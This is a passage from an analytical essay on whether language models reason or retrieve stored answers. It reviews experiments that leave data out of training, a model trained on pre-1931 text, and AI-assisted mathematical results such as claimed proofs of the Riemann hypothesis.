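| 14B, easier math and harder code | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 | 43.8 |

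The recommended mix doubled the 7B model's score on the 2024 AIME, but that was only three more correct answers on a 30-question exam. The opposite mix also beat the original data on both AIME exams, and with the 14B model it tied with the recommended mix on the 2025 exam. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 400 programming problems, the two altered mixes were 5.3 points apart for the 7B model, which is within the margin of error of about 6.5 points for two independent samples of that size. MATH-500 is a poor test for these models because Qwen2.5 can recite many of its problems. The retraining therefore only weakly supports the claims about difficulty.

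Kou and colleagues also estimated the influence of individual tokens in the training examples. In mathematical reasoning, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly connecting words such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore", and in code they were mostly headings and syntax. They interpret the connecting words as a sign of logical reasoning, but the words might equally be a sign of style, because a model fine-tuned on R1's text has to learn to write like R1 before it can give R1's responses a high probability. As with the slope questions, influence on the probability of a response reflects both the method and the way the response presents it.

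### Open models and reinforcement learning

The Qwen2.5 models learned to imitate a reasoning model's text. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own responses, so researchers studying a model trained this way would have to save those responses and estimate their influence along with that of the pretraining text.

*Olmo 3* (2025) makes this more practical. Its developers released a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, along with its training data and intermediate versions. Researchers could give the slope questions to each version and see whether documents that show the method still rank high after reinforcement learning. They could also count how often each answer occurs in the whole corpus, to find out whether the answers to small sums rank low because the model doesn't use them or because it has seen so many copies.

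## Models trained on corpora with something deliberately left out

Influence scores estimate which text a model used. Researchers can test generalization more directly by choosing the whole training corpus, leaving out one kind of problem, and checking whether the model can still solve it. No other use of training data gives stronger evidence about generality, because researchers know the model has no stored answer to recall, and they can change the corpus again to find out what it needed instead.

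Only a developer could run this kind of experiment on a leading model, and each change to the corpus would require retraining it. Most of these experiments therefore use small models, and many use less realistic text generated by a program. Three of the best-known studies also seem to contradict each other.

### Addition with a hole in the data

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, tested whether models add by applying a rule or by relying on similar sums they have seen. They took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, held out the 441 in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, and fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on the rest.

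GPT-2 solved sums near the edge of the block left out of training but failed in the middle, where the closest training sums were about ten away. It got every held-out sum right when a random 30% were left out instead. The failures appeared wherever the block was placed and disappeared when it was only about ten numbers wide. Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 showed similar failures. Someone who had learned to add would find 50 + 50 no harder than 30 + 30, so this is good evidence that these models relied on nearby training sums when they answered directly.

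Training on examples that showed the working digit by digit changed which sums GPT-2 got wrong. It could then solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The tens column of 42 + 43 needs only 4 + 4, which appeared in the ones column of other training sums. The tens column of 47 + 48 needs 4 + 4 + 1, and every sum with that step was in the block left out of the training data.

Hu and colleagues conclude that writing out the working does not make a model follow rules, but this seems to conflict with their own definition. They call a model rule-based if it needs only a finite set of basic facts that a reasonable training set can cover. Adding two digits and a carry takes at most 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 facts. The model seems to have correctly combined the facts it had seen and failed where the researchers had removed one. It was still rigid, since a person who knows that 4 + 4 is 8 can add the carried 1.

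A different training format helped much more. The researchers put a short program for column addition in the prompt and trained models to quote the relevant line at each step. After fine-tuning this way on sums of up to five digits, Llama 2 7B solved 91.1% of nine-digit sums, compared with less than 40% with ordinary written working.

The study controls only the fine-tuning data, and all of these models had already been trained on other text. Llama's earlier training data may have included long additions, so the successes are less informative than the failures.

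### School mathematics with longer problems

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided that problem by training a model from scratch on math problems written by a program. The program generates a network of quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of classrooms in a school and the number of backpacks in each classroom. It describes the network in English sentences in shuffled order, asks for one quantity, and writes a solution with one operation per step. To keep the arithmetic easy, it replaces every result with its remainder after division by 23, so 7 × 22 gives 16 instead of 154.

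The model was a version of GPT-2 with about 100 million parameters, trained on problems with at most 21 operations. Even without the names and numbers, solutions of that length can follow at least 90 trillion templates, far too many for the model to store. The researchers also reserved some templates for testing, so even test problems of familiar length used templates the model had not seen.

The model solved 99.5% of problems with 21 operations, 96.0% with 28 and 84.3% with 32, where a solution counted only if every step was right. It also almost never calculated a quantity it did not need, so it must have identified the relevant quantities in a network it had never seen. Recalling or lightly adapting stored solutions could hardly produce these results, so they are strong evidence for the procedure view for this model and this kind of problem.

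Longer problems offer more chances to make a mistake, but that explains little of the drop from 99.5% to 84.3%. If steps fail independently and equally often,

accuracy = (reliability of one step)^(number of steps)

On problems with 21 operations, the model was about 99.98% reliable per step. At the same reliability, it would have solved about 99% of problems with 32 operations. Its actual score corresponds to about 99.5% per step, so each step was roughly 20 times as likely to go wrong. The method worked beyond the training data, but less reliably.

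Accuracy also depended on the network's shape. A model with 4 layers solved 27.3% of the 32-operation problems, while a model with 20 layers and about half as many parameters solved 87.4%. A researcher who tested only the 4-layer model might have concluded that language models cannot learn to solve longer problems from such data.

### Two operations on strings of letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters to apply two operations in sequence to short strings of letters. One operation is the rot-13 cipher, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models wrote the intermediate string before the answer.

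The models got 100% right when the test used the same combinations of operations as the training data. They got 0.01% right when they had trained on three of the four possible combinations and the test used the fourth. Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

However, the training data allowed another interpretation of the task. Suppose the missing combination is two consecutive shifts. In the other three combinations, rot-13 always follows an initial shift, so a model could ignore the second instruction after a shift and still get every training example right. On the test, it would make the first shift correctly and then apply rot-13. The results fit this closely, since the intermediate string was always right and the final answer almost never was. The models did not learn what each instruction meant on its own, but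 their training did not penalize this.

Some of the other tests were impossible. In one, models trained only on rot-13 applied twice had to shift letters, an operation they had never seen, and they scored 0%. Similarly, models trained only on four-letter strings had never seen the length vary, and they added or dropped letters when given strings of three or five.

Models learned the new combination quickly when about 15 in every 100,000 training examples came from the missing data. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that models depend on similar patterns in the training data. We would also expect this result if the models had learned the operations and needed only a few examples to rule out the wrong interpretation.

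### Why the results differ

An obvious explanation is that Zhao's test was further from the training data. Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem that limits how badly a model can do when the test differs from the training data:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × distance + allowance for sampling error

Here B is the largest possible loss, and the distance is 0 when the two sets of problems have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. Problems with 32 operations do not overlap with problems of up to 21, so their distance is 1. The theorem's upper bound on the loss is then 2B plus another term, and the loss is always below that. By this measure Ye's long problems are as far from the training data as Zhao's new combinations, yet Ye's model solved 84% of the long problems.

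Variety in the training data is a better explanation. Ye's model had to read every sentence, because the problems had trillions of possible structures and no shortcut would have worked on all of them. Zhao's models saw at most three combinations in the main test. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes several studies in which models handled new combinations once the training data were varied enough or covered enough of the possibilities.

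In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) describe an experiment closely comparable to Zhao's. They used five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing a string or removing repeats, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on short chains of them. At each written step, the model listed the current string and the remaining operations. The table gives accuracy in percent on chains of different lengths.

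| Chains in training | Written steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 3 and 5 steps | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

The researchers also left one operation out of all the longer chains, so that it appeared in the training data only on its own. The model still solved 67% to 87% of nine-step chains, depending on the operation. Zhao's models failed a very similar test almost completely.

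Liang and colleagues explain the success by proving that the error on a whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its steps. In the simplest case, if each of nine steps goes wrong 1% of the time, the chain goes wrong at most 9% of the time. The bound holds only if the steps resemble those in training and the written working contains everything the next step needs. When the researchers removed from each step the list of remaining operations and the input, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%.

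Format and variety therefore both seem to matter, but this study can't show how much of the success came from Qwen's earlier training on the web, which surely included text about reversing lists. Pretraining and size are not enough by themselves. Zhao's group also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, both larger than Liang's model, and these models failed in similar ways to the small models.

The results of Hu's group fit the same pattern. Models that answered directly had to produce sums missing from their training data, while models that wrote out the digits needed only familiar steps and failed when the training data lacked a step. Together, these results are evidence about generality, and they suggest that the useful question is which parts of a problem a model has seen and in how many combinations.

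### Reinforcement learning on a known corpus

Most current reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, which the experiments above leave out. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on generated problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths and counted how many the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts.

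Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could already solve occasionally, raised this measure by up to 42 points on problems beyond the original range. The gains vanished when the practice problems were much harder. On problems of familiar length, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable but did not enable it to solve new ones.

The researchers also varied the share of pretraining text that described problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. These examples all had only two operations. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning did not carry the skill over to that setting. When it was 1%, the skill carried over, even to problems with 20 operations. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1% is still about 100 million tokens.

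Before reinforcement learning, this model solved almost no problems with 15 or more operations, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the longest in its training data. Ye's model had about the same number of parameters and did well on problems 1.5 times as long as the longest in its own training data. The number of steps is evidently also a poor measure of how far a problem is from the training data, and it isn't clear which of the many differences between the two setups caused the different results.

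The best-controlled study of 2026 in this area, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess. Shen, Li and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them on possible continuations written out as reasoning and rewarded them for solving puzzles. No board position appeared in more than one of the three datasets (games, training puzzles and test puzzles), and a puzzle counted as solved only if the model got every move right.

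On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could lead the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, though it also strengthened some wrong moves. A model trained this way does more than repeat the most common continuation in its corpus. But when the larger models got 16 attempts per puzzle, they solved hardly any more puzzles after reinforcement learning than before, so most of the benefit came from choosing better among moves they could already produce.

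### A construction the model never saw

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024), Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. They took a corpus of natural text with about as many words as a person hears in childhood, removed the sentences containing this construction, and trained small models on the rest.

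The models still learned the construction better than scrambled versions of it, such as ones with the words in a different order. Removing related phrases such as "a few days" as well made the models worse at the construction, so they seem to have learned it partly from those phrases. In another experiment, models learned the construction better when the examples in their training data were more varied, which agrees with the results on generated problems.

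This is good evidence against the idea that a model can only reproduce constructions it has stored. It is weaker evidence against approximate retrieval, because "a few days" is very close to "a beautiful five days", and a model that blends similar phrases might accept both. Dai and colleagues, who removed the sentences with the highest influence scores, also found that models learn grammar from indirect examples. Neither study involves multi-step reasoning.

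### A language model from 1930

A cutoff date can remove a whole field of knowledge. Benchmarks written after a model's training also rely on a cutoff date, but only a few months or years separate them from the training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation.

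No programming language existed in 1930, so the researchers tested whether models trained on the old text could learn Python from examples. They put several Python functions in the prompt, asked for a new one from the HumanEval benchmark, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. These models did far worse than their modern counterparts, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to a program in the prompt.

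In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues say this suggests that the model understands inverse functions.

That is possible, but one success in 100 attempts is weak evidence. If the model copied the function and made a small, roughly random change, and this produced the right program 3% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. It would help to know how often the model chose the minus sign compared with other small changes, and whether it could also reverse other kinds of function. If the corpus really contained no Python, the program can't have come from a stored Python solution,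 but most of it came from the prompt.

The low overall score is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean either that models generalize poorly beyond their training data or that a few examples are not enough to learn programming from. The twins' texts also differ in quality as well as date, because software had to transcribe the old documents from scans. In the researchers' tests, models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The old-text model still performed similarly to its twin on basic language and number tasks, so those skills do not seem to depend on the modern web.

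### Leaks from later years

Levine and colleagues describe models of this kind as free of contamination by construction, but some later text got into talkie's training data. A smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his legislation, and the larger one can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Later text can get in when old books have modern introductions or footnotes, or when catalogs give the wrong date.

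A few pages of a computer manual in the training data might affect the result of a programming test, unlike a few pages about Roosevelt. The version of talkie that answers questions is less suitable for such tests than the base model, because its developers trained it further with feedback from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

One way to look for leaks is to check whether text from after the cutoff is harder for the model to predict. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports this difficulty for several models in bits per byte, which is lower for text the model predicts better. The base version of talkie needed 1.41 times as many bits per byte for text from after its cutoff as for earlier text, and a 7-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1913 needed 1.30 times as many. A leak would lower the ratio, but so would badly transcribed old text, which is hard to predict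 whether or not the model was trained on text from that period. An average over many documents would also miss a single leaked page, which might be enough to give away a scientific discovery.

### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He said a system able to do this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI).

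This test doesn't work for talkie, because text from the 1920s discusses Einstein's theory. Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on later inventions instead, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. A model for the relativity test would need an earlier cutoff, which leaves less text to train on. It would also need text in other languages, since much of the relevant physics and mathematics was in German, French and Italian, while talkie's corpus is mainly English.

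The developer of GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model, has begun a similar experiment with an even earlier cutoff. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes further training on physics texts from before 1900, followed by fine-tuning and a stage called "discovery RL". The developer had to start from a special version of the model because the standard one had trained on some text from after 1900.

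The answer can also leak through reinforcement learning. If the program that grades the model's ideas rewards any step toward modern physics, the model can learn the theory from the rewards. A researcher who knows the answer can also give it away through well-chosen hints. It would be safer to write the prompts in advance and reward only agreement with observations known at the time, such as the slow drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not fully explain.

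A success under these conditions would be excellent evidence of novelty, but a failure would mean very little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model of this size has a 5% chance of finding the theory if the procedure view is right and a 0.1% chance if the retrieval view is right. A success would favor the procedure view by 50 to 1, while a failure would favor the retrieval view by only about 1.05 to 1, because a small model trained on old scans will probably fail under either view.

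## New mathematical results and the search for their sources

Open problems in mathematics have no known answers that researchers would need to remove from the training data. They therefore offer some of the benefits of a date-limited corpus, and researchers can give them to the largest models. A correct solution is evidence of novelty because it rules out one explanation, that the model had stored the finished answer.

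A model that produces a new result may have combined techniques it had read about. A new answer often needs no new technique. For example, two 40-digit numbers picked at random have almost certainly never been multiplied before, but anyone can multiply them with the method taught in school. To find out how much a model added, mathematicians first have to check that the problem was really open, then trace where the model's method came from.

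### Erdős problems that someone had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. According to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in 2023, at first for his own use. On Bloom's website, marking a problem "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

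That guarantees little, as became clear in October 2025. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the problems, and it gave him a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Google's Gemini later found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper solved another problem, though the paper's author hadn't realized it.

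These were useful literature searches, but they are not evidence of mathematical reasoning. They also show how easily a model could reproduce a forgotten proof that everyone then mistakes for a new one.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, started a public page that records what AI contributed to each problem. By early 2026, Scientific American reported, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to the "solved" column, mostly by searching the literature. In many other cases, models had pieced together existing theorems, often in dialogue with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human input.

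Those labels depend on failed searches, so they can change. Tao described Problem 728, for example, as solved more or less autonomously by AI, after some feedback on a first attempt. Nobody had found the result in print, though searches turned up similar results with similar proofs. He noted that in most of the earlier cases, someone later found a solution in the literature.

A failed search lowers the chance of an earlier solution without eliminating it. Suppose that half of the problems models solve already have a solution in print, and that a search finds such a solution 80% of the time. (Both numbers are invented.) After a search that finds nothing, the chance that a solution exists anyway is

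(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

In May 2026 Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues presented an agent that solved 9 open Erdős problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). The agent verified each step in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that a proof is correct. This check doesn't show whether the proof is new, which only people searching the literature can establish.

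An earlier solution does not prove that the model recalled it, since the model may have found the same argument independently. Comparing the methods is more informative. Physics World describes an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years, starting from Erdős's probabilistic framing. A language model started from a different point and reached a correct proof in less than a page, whereas earlier solutions by language models had used standard techniques. A model that blended published attempts at this problem would probably have taken the probabilistic approach too. The approach this model took may still have been familiar to specialists in another area.

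### Questions with the answers withheld

The people who produced the Erdős solutions could only hope that no earlier proof existed. *First Proof*, a project by a group of research mathematicians, avoids most of this difficulty by using questions whose answers its organizers know to be unpublished. Its first ten questions came from the organizers' own research, and Kolda explains in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that team members had solved them without publishing the solutions. The team posted the answers online in encrypted form, and *First Proof* (2026) invited anyone to try the questions on an AI system and share the results before the team released the key on February 13, 2026.

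That first round was an open invitation, so it is hard to say how much help each system had. The second round was a proper test in which four AI systems attempted ten new problems and a jury of anonymous specialists judged the answers. The best system got 6 out of 10, and Nature concluded that the systems did not match the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians.

Six correct answers to unpublished research questions are strong evidence of novelty. They are only a rough guide to generality, because a score of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. An unpublished theorem can also closely resemble a published one, so the specialists' view of each method matters as well as the score. The project also covers only the last stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and the definitions.

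Even so, the test has an advantage over most announcements by AI companies because it counts failures. One success shows that a model can produce an answer it had not stored, but nobody can judge how general that ability is without knowing how many problems the model attempted.

Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, on 67 problems, many of which asked for the best value of some quantity. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, equaled it in 36 and fell short in the other 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The language model may have read the known solutions to the 36 problems where it tied, but it could not have read the 23 improved solutions, because nobody had them. Gómez-Serrano thought that an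 expert in the area might have obtained any one of the improvements in a few months.

### A hypothesis that most of the literature assumed

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which each of many conditions involves three true-or-false variables and the solver must find values that satisfy all of them. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than zero. The new algorithm, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) summarized it, has a running time of roughly

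exp(n ÷ √(log n))

The divisor √(log n) is only about 3.7 for a million variables, but it grows without limit, so the exponent eventually falls below δn for any δ.

Computer scientists had used the hypothesis for years to argue that other problems are hard, so a model's training data would have included a great deal of text that treated it as true. The model could not have memorized a correct refutation, and combining the usual statements about the hypothesis would have produced a defense of it. The model might still have assembled the algorithm from known components.

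*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model discovered the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. OpenAI released its result on October 26. If the October 16 date is right, Anthropic's model cannot have learned the algorithm from OpenAI's release. People tend to make the same discovery at about the same time once the ideas it builds on are available, so the close timing is slight evidence that the algorithm recombines existing ideas rather than arising independently of them.

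### Sources outside the training data

A method can also reach a model through its prompt. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, had been working on the problem together. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that word of their method had reached OpenAI before its researchers sent the prompt that produced the solution. OpenAI denies this.

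A search of the training corpus can't establish where a method came from, because the corpus doesn't include hints given in prompts. Finding the source requires the prompts and the record of the model's attempts, which companies seldom publish in full.

The source of Buckmaster and Alpöge's own method is clear, since mathematicians can read the papers it is based on. Tao (2026) explained that the pair had extended Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, which builds a solution in stages by adding small, rapidly varying corrections. The slower parts of the flow amplify these corrections until the corrections dominate. With substantial help from AI, Buckmaster and Alpöge made the approach work when the outside force acting on the fluid is smooth, which earlier work had not achieved. This was a new theorem from an existing program of research, and Tao called it "a remarkable achievement".

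### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as the claim that the number of primes up to n is close to what it would be if each whole number x were prime with probability 1 ÷ ln x, with an error never much larger than √n. Up to a million, this rule gives about 78,630 primes, and there are actually 78,498. The error is about 130, well below √1,000,000, which is 1,000. Equivalently, the hypothesis is that the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, equals zero only at points on a certain "critical line".

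AI produced a partial result first. OpenAI's October 6 release included a proof that none of these zeros is more than 3/8 from the line. Experts soon read the proof, which has not happened with many recent AI proofs. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one connected existing ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

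On November 20 Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full hypothesis, which he had produced with Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The code builds directly only on Mathlib, a shared library of about two million lines, so it has to supply whatever modern number theory Mathlib lacks. Much of the Lean text must therefore be new even where the mathematics is old.

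*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide to the code, divides the argument into three parts:

1. Use tools from number theory to limit how far certain sums over primes can rise, across very long ranges of numbers.
2. Show that a zero to the right of the critical line would make those sums rise further than that, so there is none.
3. Use the symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left.

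The guide describes the second and third parts as well understood. The difficulty is in the first part, which uses long chains of "theta lifts" (a way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another), Galois representations, and methods related to Iwasawa theory. Number theorists had all of these tools decades before language models. If the proof contains a new idea, it is probably in how the first part combines them.

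Experts' early impressions agree with this. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and other fields. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

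A fuller verdict will take time, because there is no paper for people to read. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would be over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was 60,000. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

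The only known text from which Claude could have learned the finished proof in training is a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Other mathematicians had been reading the draft privately for months, but it became public only on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and readers reported problems in it within hours. It is therefore a very unlikely source for a proof that passed every check.

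It is harder to separate Claude's contribution from Alpöge's. He guided the work for months, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), says he does not know how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill with AI and how much reflects better models and more computing power. He suspects it is some of both. The proof is therefore evidence about a mathematician and a model working together. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, which makes them better evidence about what a model can do alone.

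### Record curves from a technique of 2006

The source of the technique is known in a case involving elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution in fractions, and similar steps produce infinitely many more. The rank of a curve, which is 1 in this example, is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions, apart from a finite number of special ones.

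Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). Anyone with the right software can check the result. Although the record is excellent evidence that nobody had already stored the curve, it is weak evidence about reasoning, because a better-organized search with more computing power might have found the same curve.

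### Is it all recombination?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) adds that, as far as he has heard, the proof introduces no new techniques or concepts. He compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by brute force. Zador, who is not a mathematician, makes the same comparison in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*.

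Marcus may well be right about the techniques, but brute-force search and retrieval are different explanations, and they partly conflict. Deep Blue won by examining positions nobody had seen rather than by recalling similar games. A skeptic who attributes the proof to search can no longer claim that the model was reconstructing something close to stored text.

Search alone isn't enough either. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and 1,000 known results could be used at each. That makes 10¹⁵⁰ possible sequences, so picking at random would never work. Even a solver that could narrow each choice to three would face about 7 × 10²³ sequences. Lean eliminates the invalid steps, but most valid steps lead nowhere. Someone or something has to judge which partial results are worth pursuing, and in this case Claude and Alpöge shared that work. Calling a proof a "recombination" describes what it is made of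 but doesn't explain much about how anyone chose the pieces, and choosing them is most of the difficulty.

The term can also be used so broadly, like "approximate retrieval", that no evidence counts against it, since every Lean proof is a sequence of steps that the axioms allow. A skeptic could make the claim testable by stating in advance which problems cannot be solved by combining published techniques.

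Tao came close to doing this in March 2026, when he said in an interview that mathematicians were "pretty sure" the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas (quoted in Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). If the proof contains such a connection, Alpöge and Claude found one. If it doesn't, the problem required less originality than experts believed, and solving it is weaker evidence of originality than its fame suggests.

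Zador's map of the proof suggests a way to measure this. He sorts the steps of several human and AI proofs by field of mathematics, then calculates what share of the links between steps join two different fields. A proof with many links that no earlier paper had made would be hard to explain as a blend of similar solutions. His map is a rough start, because software sorted the steps, for some proofs using little more than file names.

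A better test would be to remove Elkies's technique, and everything that followed from it, from a training corpus, train a model on the rest, and see whether it reinvents the technique when asked for curves of high rank. A success would show that the model can invent a technique, not only use one. As with general relativity, a failure would show much less, since most mathematicians would not have invented the technique either.

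A lack of new techniques is a poor reason to say that a model does not reason, because by that standard almost no one who does mathematics reasons either. People who set rank records with Elkies's technique were reasoning, and so were Buckmaster and Alpöge when they extended someone else's approach. If a colleague had written the October proof about the zeta function, Dunn's description of it would have been high praise.

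It is still fair to draw different conclusions about a person and a model from the same proof. Few people have learned both of the distant fields that such a proof connects, whereas a leading model was trained on much of the available material on each, so finding the connection may take less insight. People can also usually explain their idea and use it again, which is evidence of generality that a single finished proof can't provide. A good test for the Riemann proof would be to ask Claude, without Alpöge's help, for a short explanation of the key estimate and an extension to functions that the Lean code does not cover.

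## Why the same data can produce different mechanisms

A new proof shows that a model had not stored the proof, but not what kind of computation produced it. That computation matters to people who define reasoning by its process, and training data say little about it directly. Training turns data into parameters, and the parameters turn a question into an answer:

parameters = training(data, settings, random choices)

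answer = model(question, parameters)

Training data traces describe how a model's answers depend on its training data. Two models' answers could depend on the data in the same way even if the models take different steps from question to answer.

### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block uses an imaginary machine to argue that behavior alone cannot show whether something is intelligent. Programmers write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It does the same after every further sentence. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

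Nobody could build Block's machine. He assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. His argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, because he is arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its inner workings.

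Block imagines Martians who behave like us but whose minds process information differently, and he thinks calling them unintelligent would be chauvinism. He claims only that some kinds of process, such as looking up every reply, do not count as intelligence.

Knowing how the answers depend on the data is not enough to identify the mechanism either. Suppose a developer adds a final training step that runs the finished model on every possible question, stores the answers in a table and deletes the model. Whatever the training data were, the table gives the same answers as the model. If the developer removes a document and repeats the whole process, the table's answers change in the same way as the model's, so leave-one-out retraining cannot distinguish the two.

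In practice, a table of answers soon becomes too big for a model to store. The sums of two numbers from 0 to 112 need only 12,769 entries, but the school problems in Ye and colleagues' study had far too many templates for their small network to store. Success on new questions can therefore rule out a complete table, but not show which of many other processes the model uses.

### One training set, several mechanisms

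In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues observed a network change how it computed its answers while its training data stayed the same. They trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design behind most language models, on sums that wrap around at 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

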